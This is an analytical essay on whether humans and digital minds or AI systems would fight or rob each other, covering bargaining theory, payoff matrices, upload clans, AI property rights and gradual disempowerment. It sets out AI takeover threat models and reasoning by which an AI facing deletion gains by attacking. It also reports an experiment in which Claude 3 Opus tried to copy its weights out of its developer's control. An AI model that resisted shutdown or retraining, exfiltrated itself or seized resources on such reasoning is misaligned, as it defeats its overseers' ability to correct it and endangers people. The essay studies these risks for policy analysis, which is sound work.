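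Copying digital minds can change the balance between groups within a few years. In one of the models of Cederman and colleagues, the risk of war is highest when an excluded group makes up about 37 per cent of the combined population of that group and the group in power. Much weaker groups have no hope of winning, while stronger ones may get concessions without fighting. If an excluded digital population began at 1 per cent of the total and doubled every year while the number of humans stayed the same, it would reach 39 per cent in six years and 91 per cent in ten. It might not stay near the riskiest share for long, but neither side would have much time to adjust. Headcount is also a crude guide to the strength of minds that differ in speed and may not control any weapons. Bargaining theory addresses why such a shift can make fighting attractive to a side that expects to lose ground.

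Digital minds and humans also couldn't have children together in the ordinary way. Mixed families can blur the boundary between human groups over generations, though they did not stop the killing in Rwanda. Jha explains the peaceful ports by trade, charity and shared organisations, so intermarriage isn't essential to peace. Without it, though, digital minds and humans would lack one of the ways in which two peoples have sometimes merged. A person with both a biological body and an upload might partly make up for this, since she would have relatives on both sides.

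### Could copies of one mind act together?

Hanson's argument about short people depends on how hard it is for them to organise. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argued that copies of one mind could overcome this difficulty. He described superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members would accept deletion to serve their shared aims. A group could save a copy that had passed many tests of loyalty, start each worker from that state, and replace workers before their goals drifted. Such groups would spend less on supervision and have fewer traitors, so Shulman expected competition to favour them.

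Trust matters most in a conspiracy. Suppose 1,000 unrelated people plan a revolt and each has a 1 per cent chance of telling the police. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them keep quiet is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If they were instead 1,000 copies so alike that either all of them talked or none did, the chance of silence would be 99 per cent. Real copies would fall between these extremes, depending on how far their experiences had diverged.

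Joining a rebellion would also be less frightening for uploads. Cederman and colleagues review a long debate about why anyone risks death in a rebellion when others could fight for them. An upload soldier with a recent backup risks only a few days of memory, and if she believes that her copies are also her, she gains from their victory even if nobody restores her. Hanson thought this had no clear military implications, because it makes soldiers cheaper for everyone and doesn't show whether attack or defence has the advantage. But soldiers would not become cheaper for a government whose own soldiers are biological humans.

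Hanson is less sure than Shulman that copies would stay united. He expects some clans to be very loyal and others to fight constantly. He notes that identical twins raised together differ more than twins raised apart, apparently because they try to, and thinks a member of a million-copy clan would try even harder. Frequent resets would limit this divergence, but each reset erases what the worker has learned since the last save, a significant loss in any job where experience matters.

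Fear of setting a precedent might restrain several clans of digital minds better than a single clan. Small clans that helped a large one seize human property would have to wonder whether they would be next. But the clans could treat the line between digital minds and humans as a more natural place to stop than a line based on height or hair color. Their restraint would then depend on how many clans there were, how evenly matched they were, and whether the smaller ones had alliances with humans.

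The similarity that helps copies conspire also makes them easier to predict. If a government suspected that a clan of copies was disloyal, it could run a copy of one member in a closed simulation, offer her a place in a revolt and see what she did. If the other members were similar enough to her, it would learn something about all of them. But the government would have to hold and deceive a mind that had committed no crime, and if the clan found out, it would have a new reason to rebel.

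## Why two groups may fight although both lose by it

War destroys things the winner could have used. If digital minds and humans fought over land and electricity, they would wreck some of the power stations and data centres at stake, and many on both sides would die. Even bitter enemies should therefore prefer a settlement that gives each side what it could expect from war, plus part of what the war would have destroyed. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why leaders who understand this still sometimes fight. He wrote about states, but his model fits any two sides that have something to divide and no authority above them to enforce a deal.

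### Bargains that both sides prefer to war

Suppose sides A and B dispute something worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and the war costs A an amount a and B an amount b. On average, the two sides can expect:

A's result from war = p − a

B's result from war = 1 − p − b

A does better in peace than in war if its share is larger than p − a, and B does if A's share is smaller than p + b. Any division that gives A a share between p − a and p + b is therefore better for both than war. This range is a + b wide, so a more destructive war leaves a wider range of agreements that both would prefer to fighting.

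Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give an example in which humans and AI systems each have a 50 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 per cent of all resources. Each side would get 40 per cent on average from fighting, so both would do better with any peaceful split that gives each more than that.

A peaceful settlement in this model can still leave the weaker side with little. If A has an 80 per cent chance of winning, and fighting would lose each side the equivalent of 10 per cent of the disputed goods, any settlement that both would accept gives A between 70 and 90 per cent of those goods. Humans who became much weaker than digital minds could lose most of what they own without a war.

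### Three reasons bargains fail

Fearon's first reason is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and each gains by exaggerating that strength. Suppose A believes it would win with probability 0.8, B believes A's chance is 0.5, and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the disputed prize by fighting. A won't take less than 0.7 of the prize and B won't give up more than 0.6, so no division satisfies both. B may have good evidence for its view, such as a secret weapon, but showing the weapon to A could make it useless. Digital minds could hide backups and extra copies of themselves, and humans could hide ways of shutting them down.

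A bargain can also fail because the stakes are hard to divide. For example, two groups can't both have the final say over one army. Fearon doubted that this explains many wars, since one side can usually compensate the other with something else. The sides could even draw lots, with odds that match their chances in a war, and avoid the losses of fighting. But the loser of the draw might refuse to hand over the prize. Robert Powell therefore argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that the real obstacle in such cases is getting both sides to abide by the result.

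A commitment problem arises when one side will later be strong enough to break a bargain and can't bind itself now. The two sides may agree about who would win and want the same deal, yet still fight because one knows the other won't keep it.

### Fighting early to avoid weakness later

An example with two periods shows how two groups, A and B, may fight although both lose by it. In each period, they have a prize of 1 to divide. If A starts a war in the first period, the winner takes both prizes, and A loses 0.1 by fighting. If they keep the peace, B becomes stronger before the second period.

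B can give A all of the first prize to prevent a war. But in the second period, B has no reason to offer A more than A could get by fighting then. A therefore compares the value of fighting now with the value of the whole first prize plus the value of fighting later.

| | A's chance falls from 0.8 to 0.2 | A's chance falls from 0.6 to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 2 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.5 | 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1 |
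| First period of peace, at most | 1 | 1 |
| Second period of peace | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 |
| Peace in total, at most | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| A's better choice | War | Peace |

In the first case, both sides would gain from a promise that B could be trusted to keep. If war also reduces B's payoff by 0.1, B can expect only 0.3 from it. A deal that gave A 1.6 and B 0.4 would be better for both. But A would have to receive at least 0.6 of that in the second period, and A attacks because it knows B could then get away with giving it only 0.1.

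A somewhat higher cost of war for A doesn't prevent the war. If A's cost doubles to 0.2, war now is worth 1.4 to A and peace at most 1.0. The higher cost would also apply to a later war, so it weakens the threat that protects A in the second period. A prefers peace only if its cost of war is above 0.6.

A longer future makes early war more tempting. If there are four prizes instead of two, and A's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.4 after the first period and stays there, war now is worth 2.3 to A and peace at most 2.1. The same fall in power that did not lead to war over two periods now does. Digital minds who expect to live for centuries, or humans thinking of their grandchildren, might take this longer view.

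A preventive war is one that a side starts because it expects to become weaker. The Greek historian Thucydides wrote that the growth of Athenian power, and the alarm it caused in Sparta, made war between them inevitable. Some historians explain the German decisions of July 1914 partly by fear that Russia would soon be too strong to defeat. These explanations remain disputed, and many rising powers have overtaken their rivals without a war.

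### Humans facing a growing digital population

If digital minds were multiplying, humans would be in A's position. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the total thinking done by AI systems is growing over 500 times faster than the total done by people. Today's AI systems control few weapons, but a side that does most of the engineering and planning will probably not stay militarily weak for long.

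Power might have to shift very slowly for humans to accept it. Suppose humans and digital minds are dividing a prize worth 1 every year for ever, and humans value next year's prize at 95 per cent of this year's. Humans have an 80 per cent chance of winning all of it in a war, but would lose 0.1 once by fighting. They would rather fight now than let their chance of winning fall by more than about 1 percentage point over the coming year, even if digital minds gave them the whole of this year's prize. If a war would permanently destroy half of each year's prize, they would accept a fall of up to about 6 points. A digital population that doubled every year could shift power much faster than that.

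Digital minds couldn't solve this with money, because even giving humans the whole first prize wouldn't be enough. They might do better to give up some of their future power. In the two-period example, humans who start with a 0.8 chance of winning prefer peace if their later chance stays above 0.6. Digital minds could try to guarantee this by limiting how fast they copied themselves, or by leaving humans in charge of the power stations that supply their hardware. Such limits only reassure humans who can check them, so secret copying would bring back the problem of private information.

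Speed would also leave less time to negotiate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which the events of the last century happen ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 would then have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that having to decide within 24 hours would have led to a different and much riskier choice.

The model treats humans as one player, which exaggerates the danger in some ways. People who own shares in digital labour would lose their income in a war, so they would probably oppose it and might prevent an attack that the average human would gain from. But leaders could start a war that harms most humans if they expected to benefit themselves.

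### Digital minds facing deletion

The same reasoning applies in reverse when humans plan to delete a digital mind or change its goals. It may be strongest today and may have no strength left if it waits. Suppose it is A in the two-period example but expects nothing from peace. War is worth 2p − 0.1, so fighting is the better choice whenever its chance of success, p, is above 5 per cent. Threatening further punishment wouldn't deter it because, as Salib and Goldstein point out, an AI system that already expects deletion has nothing left for a court to take.

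Humans could make digital minds less tempted to fight by giving them something to gain from waiting. Bostrom and Shulman's proposal to store restricted AI systems and compensate them later would do this, if the systems believed that someone would restart them. Some digital minds might not resist at all, because they serve willingly and don't mind being switched off.

The philosopher Maria Sekatskaya (2026) thinks that current AI systems already react to such threats. *Against Coercion* cites experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus. In one setting, the model tried to copy its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) out of the company's control in 35 to 80 per cent of cases, compared with 0.5 per cent in baseline tests without information about the new training goals. This suggests that a threat to change a system's goals can provoke resistance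 that nobody intended. It doesn't show that the model was calculating its chances in a conflict, and the researchers had given it the opportunity to copy its weights.

Each side's fear can strengthen the other's. A company that catches a system trying to escape has more reason to delete it quickly, and a system that expects quick deletion has more reason to escape first.

### A payoff matrix for humans and AI systems

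Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, modeled this situation for AI systems about as capable as humans but with different goals. The systems have some chance of escaping human control but can't be sure of winning. Each side can attack or ignore the other. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AI systems down, retraining them or controlling them completely. For AI systems, it means anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their goals.

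| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems attack | 1,000 each | AI systems 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI systems ignore | AI systems 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans don't attack, the AI systems get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. If humans attack, the AI systems get 1,000 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. Attacking is better for the AI systems in both cases, and the same is true for humans. Each side therefore attacks and gets 1,000, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

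The model has no option to bargain because AI systems are property under current law, so an owner can break any deal with one and keep whatever it earns. The owner also has a strong motive to replace it. In Salib and Goldstein's illustration, a system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent is worth much less to the owner than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. The owner would get most of the benefit from deleting the old system, but its retaliation could harm everyone.

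Only the ranking of the payoffs matters. If attacking a peaceful opponent brought only 2,500, each side would prefer peace as long as it expected the other to keep it. Salib and Goldstein recognise that relations between humans and AI systems might take this milder form. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve.

### Why a ban on deletion may not be enough

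An obvious remedy is to protect AI systems from deletion and forced changes to their goals, while still letting owners make them work. Suppose this raises what an obedient AI system gets from 0 to 1,500 and lowers what its owners get from 5,000 to 3,500. The system now gets more by obeying than the 1,000 it would get from a war, and humans still get more by using AI systems than the 3,000 they would get by leaving them alone. The result is peace, but if humans became kinder and left the systems alone, the systems would gain by attacking.

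Salib and Goldstein show that this peace depends on the size of the payoffs. If a successful surprise attack brings 3,999 instead of 5,000, the two sides have only 3,999 to share when humans exploit obedient AI systems. The systems will obey only if they get more than 1,000, and humans will prefer this arrangement only if they get more than 3,000, so no division of the 3,999 satisfies both.

AI systems might also doubt that the ban would last. Owners give something up whenever their AI systems are treated better, so humans would have a continuing reason to repeal the ban. And if humans expected AI systems to become stronger, they might offer protection only to gain time for an attack.

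### How contracts could make peace more valuable

Salib and Goldstein propose protecting humans by giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, so that both sides have something to lose from a conflict. Companies already have these rights without anyone having to decide whether they are conscious.

The argument begins with a sale in which a buyer would pay 3 for something worth 6 to her and 1 to the seller. If no court will enforce the sale, each gains most by cheating and ending up with both the goods and the money. Each expects the other to cheat, so they don't trade. If a court makes anyone who breaks the contract pay, both do better by keeping it. The buyer then gets goods worth 3 more to her than the price, and the seller gets 3 in money.

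Humans and AI systems couldn't rely on a single contract not to fight, because if one side broke it and won, there might be no court left to hear the case. But they could make many small contracts. For example, a company might give an AI system computing time in exchange for a new vaccine, and a court could deal with any single breach.

Property rights let an AI system keep what it earns, and fines would then deter it because it would have something to lose. The right to sue for harm prevents people from bargaining with it by threat, since an offer to buy something from an AI system is worth little if the buyer may legally destroy it.

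Trade can continue for as long as both sides survive, but a decisive attack happens only once. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001, slightly more than a successful surprise attack. With at least that many trades, peaceful trade is the better choice for a side that expects the other to trade too. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so both may still attack. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help the two sides settle on peace, because each would know what the other had publicly committed to.

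This calculation counts a trade in the distant future as much as one today. According to a footnote, discounting the future would generally just require more trades, but sometimes no number of trades is enough. If each trade is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even endless trade is worth only 3,000, and a surprise attack is better.

Frequent trade can overcome this. For someone who discounts the future by 5 per cent a year, peace is better than attack if there are at least 84 such trades a year. A mind that runs a thousand times faster and discounts by 5 per cent per subjective year needs about 83,000 per calendar year. A large economy could provide that many, but human customers would have to trade at that pace.

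### If trade is worth little to the stronger side

Salib and Goldstein argue that even if AI systems became better than humans at everything, the systems could still gain from hiring people. They describe a tax lawyer who earns 1,000 dollars an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Doing it herself would cost her 500 dollars in lost work, so she pays an accountant 300 dollars, even though the accountant takes an hour.

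Because AI systems can copy themselves, they would run short of chips or energy rather than time. Salib and Goldstein imagine a system whose goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible and which has too few chips. It could pay people to maintain its servers, since humans don't need chips to live, and use all its own computing power for mathematics. But if energy were scarce, feeding and housing humans would use up energy the system needed, so it would do better to take the power stations and let the humans starve.

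Even where trade continues, it may bring the stronger side very little. In Restrepo's model, the share of all income earned by human work eventually falls close to zero. If humans still owned a thousandth of the world's land and electricity, an AI system that could seize these with little effort or damage would gain far more from taking them than it would lose by ending trade.

Salib and Goldstein answer that taking resources by force usually brings substantial losses. A losing side can destroy what it owns, as retreating armies have done by burning their own crops. An AI system could avoid these losses only if its weapons were cheap, left resources intact and worked before anyone could respond. Salib and Goldstein concede that giving rights to a system that powerful would not restrain it. Human safety would then depend on how much damage people could do in a war, and their usefulness as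 trading partners would add little.

Expecting trade to end is also dangerous. If both sides knew that human work would become worthless on a particular date, each would want to attack just before it. Each would foresee this and want to attack a little earlier, and so on back to the present. The peace Salib and Goldstein describe therefore requires that nobody knows when trade will end. A forecast that machines will soon replace the last human workers could be dangerous even if it were wrong.

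Evidence that trade promotes peace includes Jha's study of Indian ports and an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But little of what humans could offer digital minds meets Jha's conditions for lasting peace.

### If rights speed up the shift in power

An AI system that could own property might buy weapons, political influence or the computing power to improve itself. In the two-period example, suppose humans' chance of winning a war is 0.6 in the first period and would fall to 0.4 in the second without AI property rights, or to 0.1 with them. War in the first period is worth 1.1 to humans in both cases. Peace is worth up to 1.3 without the rights but only 1.0 with them, so granting the rights would lead humans to attack when they would otherwise have kept the peace.

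Salib and Goldstein argue that giving AI systems rights seldom creates a new danger. Extremely powerful systems could defeat humans with or without rights, and weak ones can't threaten anyone. A system that needed only money to become dangerous wouldn't be weak, because it could also get money by persuading people to help it or by copying itself to other computers. In the remaining cases, they expect the gains from trade to outweigh the danger of the extra power.

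This reply partly settles the question by definition, since it counts any AI system that money would make dangerous as dangerous already. It also barely addresses timing. Two systems may both be able to threaten humans eventually, but one that can legally buy a data centre may be able to do so years sooner, and in Fearon's model a faster shift in power is more likely to cause a war.

Their proposed restrictions deal with timing better. The law could recognise an AI system's property only as long as the system didn't use its wealth to become more able to harm humans. They would also deny AI systems any right to improve themselves, to copy themselves without oversight, or to keep their activities fully private. Limits on copying and self-improvement would slow the shift in power, and less privacy would help humans judge how strong the systems were. They make no firm recommendation on voting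 rights. Foreigners and foreign companies often have secure contracts without being able to vote, because a country that taxed them too heavily would lose their business.

The restrictions would be harder to apply to uploads. An upload who studies law or pays for a faster computer is improving herself, and banning this would take away what most people consider an ordinary freedom.

### If nobody believes the promise

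A legislature that grants rights to digital minds can later repeal them. Salib and Goldstein argue that humans would not repeal digital minds' right to make contracts, because humans would profit from trading with them. People would need no special kindness to keep honouring contracts, since a contract makes both sides richer, whereas a ban on deleting digital minds makes their owners poorer. A record of kept contracts would also build trust.

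One of their own historical examples shows how this can fail. The Portuguese Inquisition singled out wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and took their property. Foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with the Portuguese because they couldn't collect a debt once the Inquisition had imprisoned the debtor. According to the historian Pieter Emmer, whom they quote, the king and the nobility could do little to stop it. Portugal as a whole lost, but the Inquisition used the property it seized to find more victims. Humans as a group might likewise gain from trading with digital minds while some company or ministry gained more by robbing them.

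Positive-sum rights don't remove the danger of preventive war as fully as Salib and Goldstein claim. In the two-period example with the large shift, A gets 0.4 more from war than from peace, so trade would have to bring A more than 0.4 that a war would destroy. A would also have to keep these gains after B became stronger. B wouldn't want to tax A so heavily that trade stopped, but it could take most of A's profit and still leave A a reason to trade. If A expected this, it might attack before B became stronger.

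Someone also has to receive the property and answer for broken contracts. Arbel and colleagues, who include Salib and Goldstein, propose giving this role to AI-run companies they call A-corps. But if an A-corp's human owners could close it whenever they liked, its AI managers would have little reason to believe the property was safe.

### A social contract with AI systems

Sekatskaya makes a similar proposal based on the philosophy of mind. *Against Coercion* (November 2026) argues that a system which can respond to reasons and tries to preserve itself is already a limited kind of agent, whether or not it is conscious. If its makers tell it to adopt their values or be destroyed, it has a reason to pretend that it has adopted them. Better monitoring would then teach it to hide its aims more carefully, and no one could permanently control a mind much faster and cleverer than their own. She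 considers a worldwide halt to AI development the safest choice in principle, but sees virtually no chance of one.

Her alternative is a "Synthetic Social Contract" in which digital agents have rights and duties. Deleting an agent would be a crime, and each would own its weights and the computing power it needs to exist. In return, agents would pay taxes and be responsible for their actions. Governments would extend the rights gradually as each side proved trustworthy. This could keep the yearly shift in power small, though the examples above suggest that the change might have to be very slow.

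She gives several reasons why a superhuman AI system would keep the contract after it no longer had to. War would endanger the power grids and chip factories it depends on. Many AI systems would exist, and the others would have reason to stop any one from seizing control, since it might turn on them next. This protects humans only if the others don't prefer to join the takeover and share the gains.

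Sekatskaya's most original reason concerns the system's values. Most people would refuse a pill that would stop them caring about babies, even if offered a reward, because they care about babies now. An AI system that truly cared about humans might refuse to rewrite itself for the same reason. If so, it could keep a promise that no one could enforce, which would solve the commitment problem. Humans would still need some way to tell such a system from one that was pretending, and she argues that today's training methods reward pretence.

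Sekatskaya agrees with Salib and Goldstein that AI systems need property and a lawful way to pursue their own goals. Their proposals differ most over privacy and changes to the systems. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems a right to improve themselves and would limit their privacy. Sekatskaya would let them change themselves, forbid others to alter them without consent, and judge them by whether they obey the law instead of inspecting their thoughts. Fearon's model supports Salib and Goldstein on these points, because hidden abilities and sudden improvements make bargains harder. Sekatskaya could reply that constant inspection is one reason a system would hide its aims.

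She leaves open how the law should count agents that can copy themselves. If every copy had her two basic rights, to continue and to own the computing power it needed, an AI system could make a million copies of itself in an afternoon and nobody could lawfully switch them off. At 500 dollars a year each, as in the earlier examples, the copies would need 500 million dollars' worth of hardware and energy every year. Humans who expected such a law might attack before it took effect.

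## Whether humans who live on property would keep it

Even without a war between humans and digital minds, humans who can't earn a wage would depend on digital minds to keep paying them rent, interest and dividends. Hanson thinks humans can reasonably hope that these payments would continue. Caplan replied that if uploads lived as fast as Hanson describes, they would soon rob the humans. Humans could also slowly lose their influence even if nobody stole from them.

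### Humans as retirees

In a passage of *The Age of Em* that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson hopes that ordinary humans will become the retirees of the upload economy. Workers today could kill retirees and take their savings, but Hanson thinks they don't, partly because this would threaten the legal, financial and political systems that everyone relies on, and partly because workers have many personal ties to retirees. He made a similar point in 1994 about children who could stop paying for their parents' pensions.

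His hope depends on uploads relying on the same laws, banks and governments as humans, or on closely connected ones, and on many uploads having personal ties to humans. He admits that the two cases differ because workers expect to retire but no upload expects to become a biological human. However, uploads would also retire, by running slowly on their savings, and a slow upload would be as easy to rob as a human. An upload with savings would therefore have a reason to oppose any law that lets workers rob idle owners. Uploads who earn barely more than their running cost would have less to protect.

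Hanson's blog post *Let’s Not Kill All The Lawyers* describes the difficulties and risks people would face if they seized others' property. Organising a seizure takes effort, so the victims must own enough to make it worthwhile. One successful seizure also makes the next one easier, so everyone has more reason to fear being next. If the victims have friends and business partners throughout society, they will probably hear of the plan early and can then retaliate or suggest a different victim.

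In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), Hanson extends the argument to AI systems, which some people worry would lack the kindness that stops humans from robbing each other. He replies that economists think people obey laws and norms mostly because they fear punishment and disapproval, not because they are kind. But he accepts that a coalition may attempt a seizure whenever it believes it has a temporary majority of force, whether or not AI exists.

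Voting also protects retirees today. In most rich democracies they vote at higher rates than young adults, and a government that cancelled pensions would probably lose the next election. Humans would have this protection only if the voting rules kept digital minds from outnumbering them at the polls. Otherwise, digital voters could take human property through a tax, even while both groups went on sharing the same courts and banks. Hanson's first condition makes people reluctant to break the law, but it gives humans much less protection against a majority that changes the law.

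Hanson also compares living among far more capable robots to retiring abroad. In *Prefer Law to Values* he reports that when he asked his students what sort of robots they would want, most chose weak, stupid, short-lived ones that would stay below humans in status. He thought this was like choosing to emigrate to a country full of sickly people. Someone choosing a country to retire to wants low prices, people she likes and laws that prevent theft. She doesn't need its people to value her skills or share her opinions. If robots used the same law with humans as among themselves, Hanson expected humans to live comfortably on their savings, though not at the center of society. One reader objected that the law would also have to prevent anyone from concentrating power. A retiree abroad can usually go home if the government turns against foreigners, but humans might have nowhere else to go.

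### When taking property would pay

*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, begins with a simple test. At first glance, creatures strong enough to take a human's property would do so if:

value of the property − cost of taking it > value of what the human would produce with it

By this test, a human who uses her own land is in more danger of losing it than one who rents it out. If she grows vegetables on a field where a data centre would earn a hundred times as much, digital minds could produce far more by taking the field. But if she has already leased it to a data centre, taking it wouldn't increase production, because the new owners would use it as the tenant did.

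Taking a human owner's property would still free the resources she consumes, which in the earlier examples could keep ten digital minds running. Her tenants would also gain by no longer paying rent, even if the economy as a whole gained nothing. Leasing property to digital minds therefore removes one motive for taking it but leaves another. To deter theft, the law has to make the penalty outweigh the rent the tenants would save.

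The kind of property humans own also matters. In Quillette, Hanson describes a mild revolution in which AI systems take only their own freedom. With AI wages close to the cost of running the systems, their owners would lose little. Humans who owned land, shares and patents instead of digital minds could stay rich through such a revolution, and would have less reason to fight it.

### Caplan's calculation

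Caplan objects that the peace would have to last a very long time, because uploads in Hanson's book experience millennia in one human year. He supposes that each generation of uploads has only a 0.5 per cent chance of taking everything humans own. He concludes on Econlib that humans would have around a 40 per cent chance of losing it all in a single human year, and that the end would come "with fire and blood".

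He doesn't say how many generations he has in mind, but 100 generations give his figure. If each has the same independent chance, the calculation is:

chance of seizure = 1 − (1 − risk per generation)^(number of generations)

With a risk of 0.005 and 100 generations, this is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent. The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Risk per generation | Generations | Chance that humans lose their property |
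|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per cent | 40 | 18 per cent |
| 0.5 per cent | 100 | 39 per cent |
| 0.05 per cent | 100 | 5 per cent |
| 0.05 per cent | 1,000 | 39 per cent |
| 0.5 per cent | 1,000 | over 99 per cent |

If uploads run a thousand times faster than humans and a generation lasts 25 subjective years, 40 generations pass in one calendar year. A thousand generations take ten calendar years at Caplan's implied pace of 100 a year. At that pace, a 30-year-old human who hopes to live on her savings for another 50 years has to keep them through 5,000 generations of uploads. For her to have a 90 per cent chance of keeping her property that long, the risk of losing it in each generation would have to be below about 1 in 47,000.

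Caplan picked 0.5 per cent to show how a small risk adds up, and he offers no evidence for it. Someone might reasonably think there is an even chance that Hanson is right and uploads would never rob humans. The one-year risk then halves to about 20 per cent. It would also fall with each peaceful year, because a year without a seizure would be evidence for Hanson. After one such year, the chance that Hanson is wrong would drop from 50 to about 38 per cent, and the risk for the following year would be about 15 per cent. After five peaceful years, the risk for the sixth would be about 3 per cent. But humans would first have to get through those five years, and at the outset this person should still put the long-run probability of a seizure close to one half.

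The calculation also assumes that each generation decides independently whether to respect human property. Human generations do this to some extent, since children grow up with different experiences from their parents. But copies begin with the attitudes of their originals, and early uploads who remember promising to respect human property might still be alive and influential after thousands of subjective years. If one generation's restraint makes the next generation's more likely, the total risk is lower than in Caplan's formula. However, millions of copies in a clan could also change their minds at about the same time.

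### Which clock the risk follows

The assumption that danger builds up in subjective time is among the most important in the formula. If the 0.5 per cent applied to 25 calendar years instead, the risk in one calendar year would be 0.02 per cent, about 2,000 times smaller than Caplan's figure.

Some causes of a seizure would develop at the speed of the minds involved, because uploads would argue, form parties, replace their leaders and forget old loyalties in subjective time. A thousand years is long enough for almost any human law or custom to disappear, and few states have lasted that long. Other causes depend on calendar time. New power stations take time to build, human voters hold elections every few years, and humans have limited hours to spend with upload friends.

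How quickly digital minds could steal human property would depend on what humans own. Shares, bank balances and access to computers exist as records, and fast minds that controlled the records could transfer all of them before a human noticed. They would have to send machines to take a farm or a mine. Humans who owned physical things near where they lived would therefore have more warning, although digital minds might also have better uses for those things.

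Hanson answered Caplan within days, in a reply that Caplan quotes in a later Econlib post. Hanson said that Caplan had read more reassurance into the book than it offered, because "a reasonable hope" was different from telling people not to worry. He expected the age of uploads to last only a year or two of calendar time before something even stranger replaced it, and he could say little about what would happen to humans after that. Caplan responded that he hadn't asked for a guarantee. He wrote that his own argument implied uploads would probably wipe humans out after one year, and he wanted to know whether that argument was wrong and, if so, why.

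Hanson's reply doesn't answer that question, because Caplan's figure already covers only one year. A better answer would be that nobody knows the risk per generation, or that copies would not decide independently. His reply also makes the hope much smaller than it first sounds, because retirees want their savings to last for decades and Hanson offers them a year or two.

Caplan himself doesn't expect the seizure, because he thinks employers would select uploads for docility. Readers who doubt that this selection would work well have more reason than he does to worry about a seizure.

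### A shrinking share of a growing economy

Humans could lose their position in the economy even if no digital mind ever stole a dollar. Suppose the economy grows by 50 per cent a year, a little faster than in Hanson's growth model with machine workers, and human wealth grows by 40 per cent after humans have paid for what they consume. After t years, the human share of all wealth is:

human share = starting share × (1.40 / 1.50)ᵗ

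After ten years humans would be 29 times richer, but the economy would be 58 times larger, so their share would have halved. If they had begun with 90 per cent of everything, they would hold 45 per cent after ten years and 11 per cent after thirty. Hanson foresaw something like this in 1994, when he told people who didn't want to be copied to get used to their descendants becoming "a declining fraction of total wealth and population", a line Hughes quoted in their debate.

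The ten-point gap could come entirely from spending. Someone with a million dollars who earns 50 per cent and spends a fifth of that return has 1.4 million at the end of the year, while a digital mind that reinvests everything has 1.5 million. The human share keeps halving only if humans spend more as they get richer. If she kept spending 100,000 dollars a year, her share would fall by less than a fifth and then stay almost constant, because her spending would soon be tiny compared with her income. Someone who started with 200,000 dollars and also spent 100,000 dollars a year would use up her whole return every year, and her share would fall by 98 per cent in ten years.

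Saving more would not close the gap if humans earned lower returns. In Quillette, Hanson gives several reasons why the wealth of AI systems might grow faster than that of humans. AI systems might be more patient, more productive or better protected against theft. They might also collect agency rents, the extra income that managers can take because distant owners don't see exactly what they do. A human who owns a chip factory but can't follow its accounts might have to offer its AI managers generous bonuses, and they might still run it partly for their own benefit. If this reduced the growth of human wealth by 2 percentage points, to 38 per cent a year, the human share would fall to 43 per cent of its starting level after ten years, instead of 50.

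Some people expect agency rents to rise with the gap in intelligence between managers and owners. Hanson replies that economic research so far doesn't support this. But that research covers human managers and human owners, whose abilities differ much less than those of a human and a superhuman AI system, so it is weak evidence either way. Owners could hire AI auditors to watch the managers, though they would then have to trust the auditors.

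A smaller share doesn't have to make anyone poorer. At these growth rates, a human could afford far more food, medicine and entertainment every year, but land is an exception because its supply is fixed. If its price rose as fast as the economy, the average human fortune would buy half as much land after ten years. Reason's reviewer thought uploads might be too rich to bother buying up what was left of the human economy. But he also reports Hanson's view that the uploads' successors could fill the Earth within a few decades, which would make even remote land valuable. Humans who owned their homes outright could stay in them, but renters would have to outbid data centres.

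According to Growiec and colleagues, inequality among a country's people is the same whether the income they don't receive goes to foreigners or to autonomous AI systems. But the difference may matter politically. A country can often nationalise foreigners' property, as many did with oil companies in the twentieth century, but it might be unable to nationalise the property of AI systems that also ran its army and power grid.

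### When governments and culture no longer need people

A small share of wealth would be less dangerous if humans could still rely on governments to protect it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, argues that people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture together. In their account, these systems serve people fairly well partly because they can't function without people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and songs and ideas spread through people. As AI systems take over these roles, that reason for serving people weakens, and companies and countries that keep humans in charge when machines would do better lose out to competitors.

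A government that relies on human taxpayers and soldiers has to keep them willing to work and fight. If companies run by AI systems paid most of the tax, and machines staffed the ministries and the police, rulers could ignore human protests with little risk. Elections might continue, but officials would answer mainly to the companies that provided the revenue. Humans living on pensions would then depend on a government that gained nothing by paying them.

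Culture could change in a similar way. Until now, an idea has had to appeal to people to survive, and one that quickly killed its believers would not have spread far. If AI systems wrote most books and news, chose what to recommend and talked mostly to each other, ideas that did humans no good could flourish. Many people might also spend more time with AI companions than with each other, and find it harder to organise to protect their interests.

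Kulveit and his co-authors think these changes would reinforce each other. Voters might want to tax machine-run companies to protect human influence, but the companies would have money for lobbying and AI systems would supply much of the news. Humans could permanently lose control, and perhaps go extinct, even if no AI system planned a takeover.

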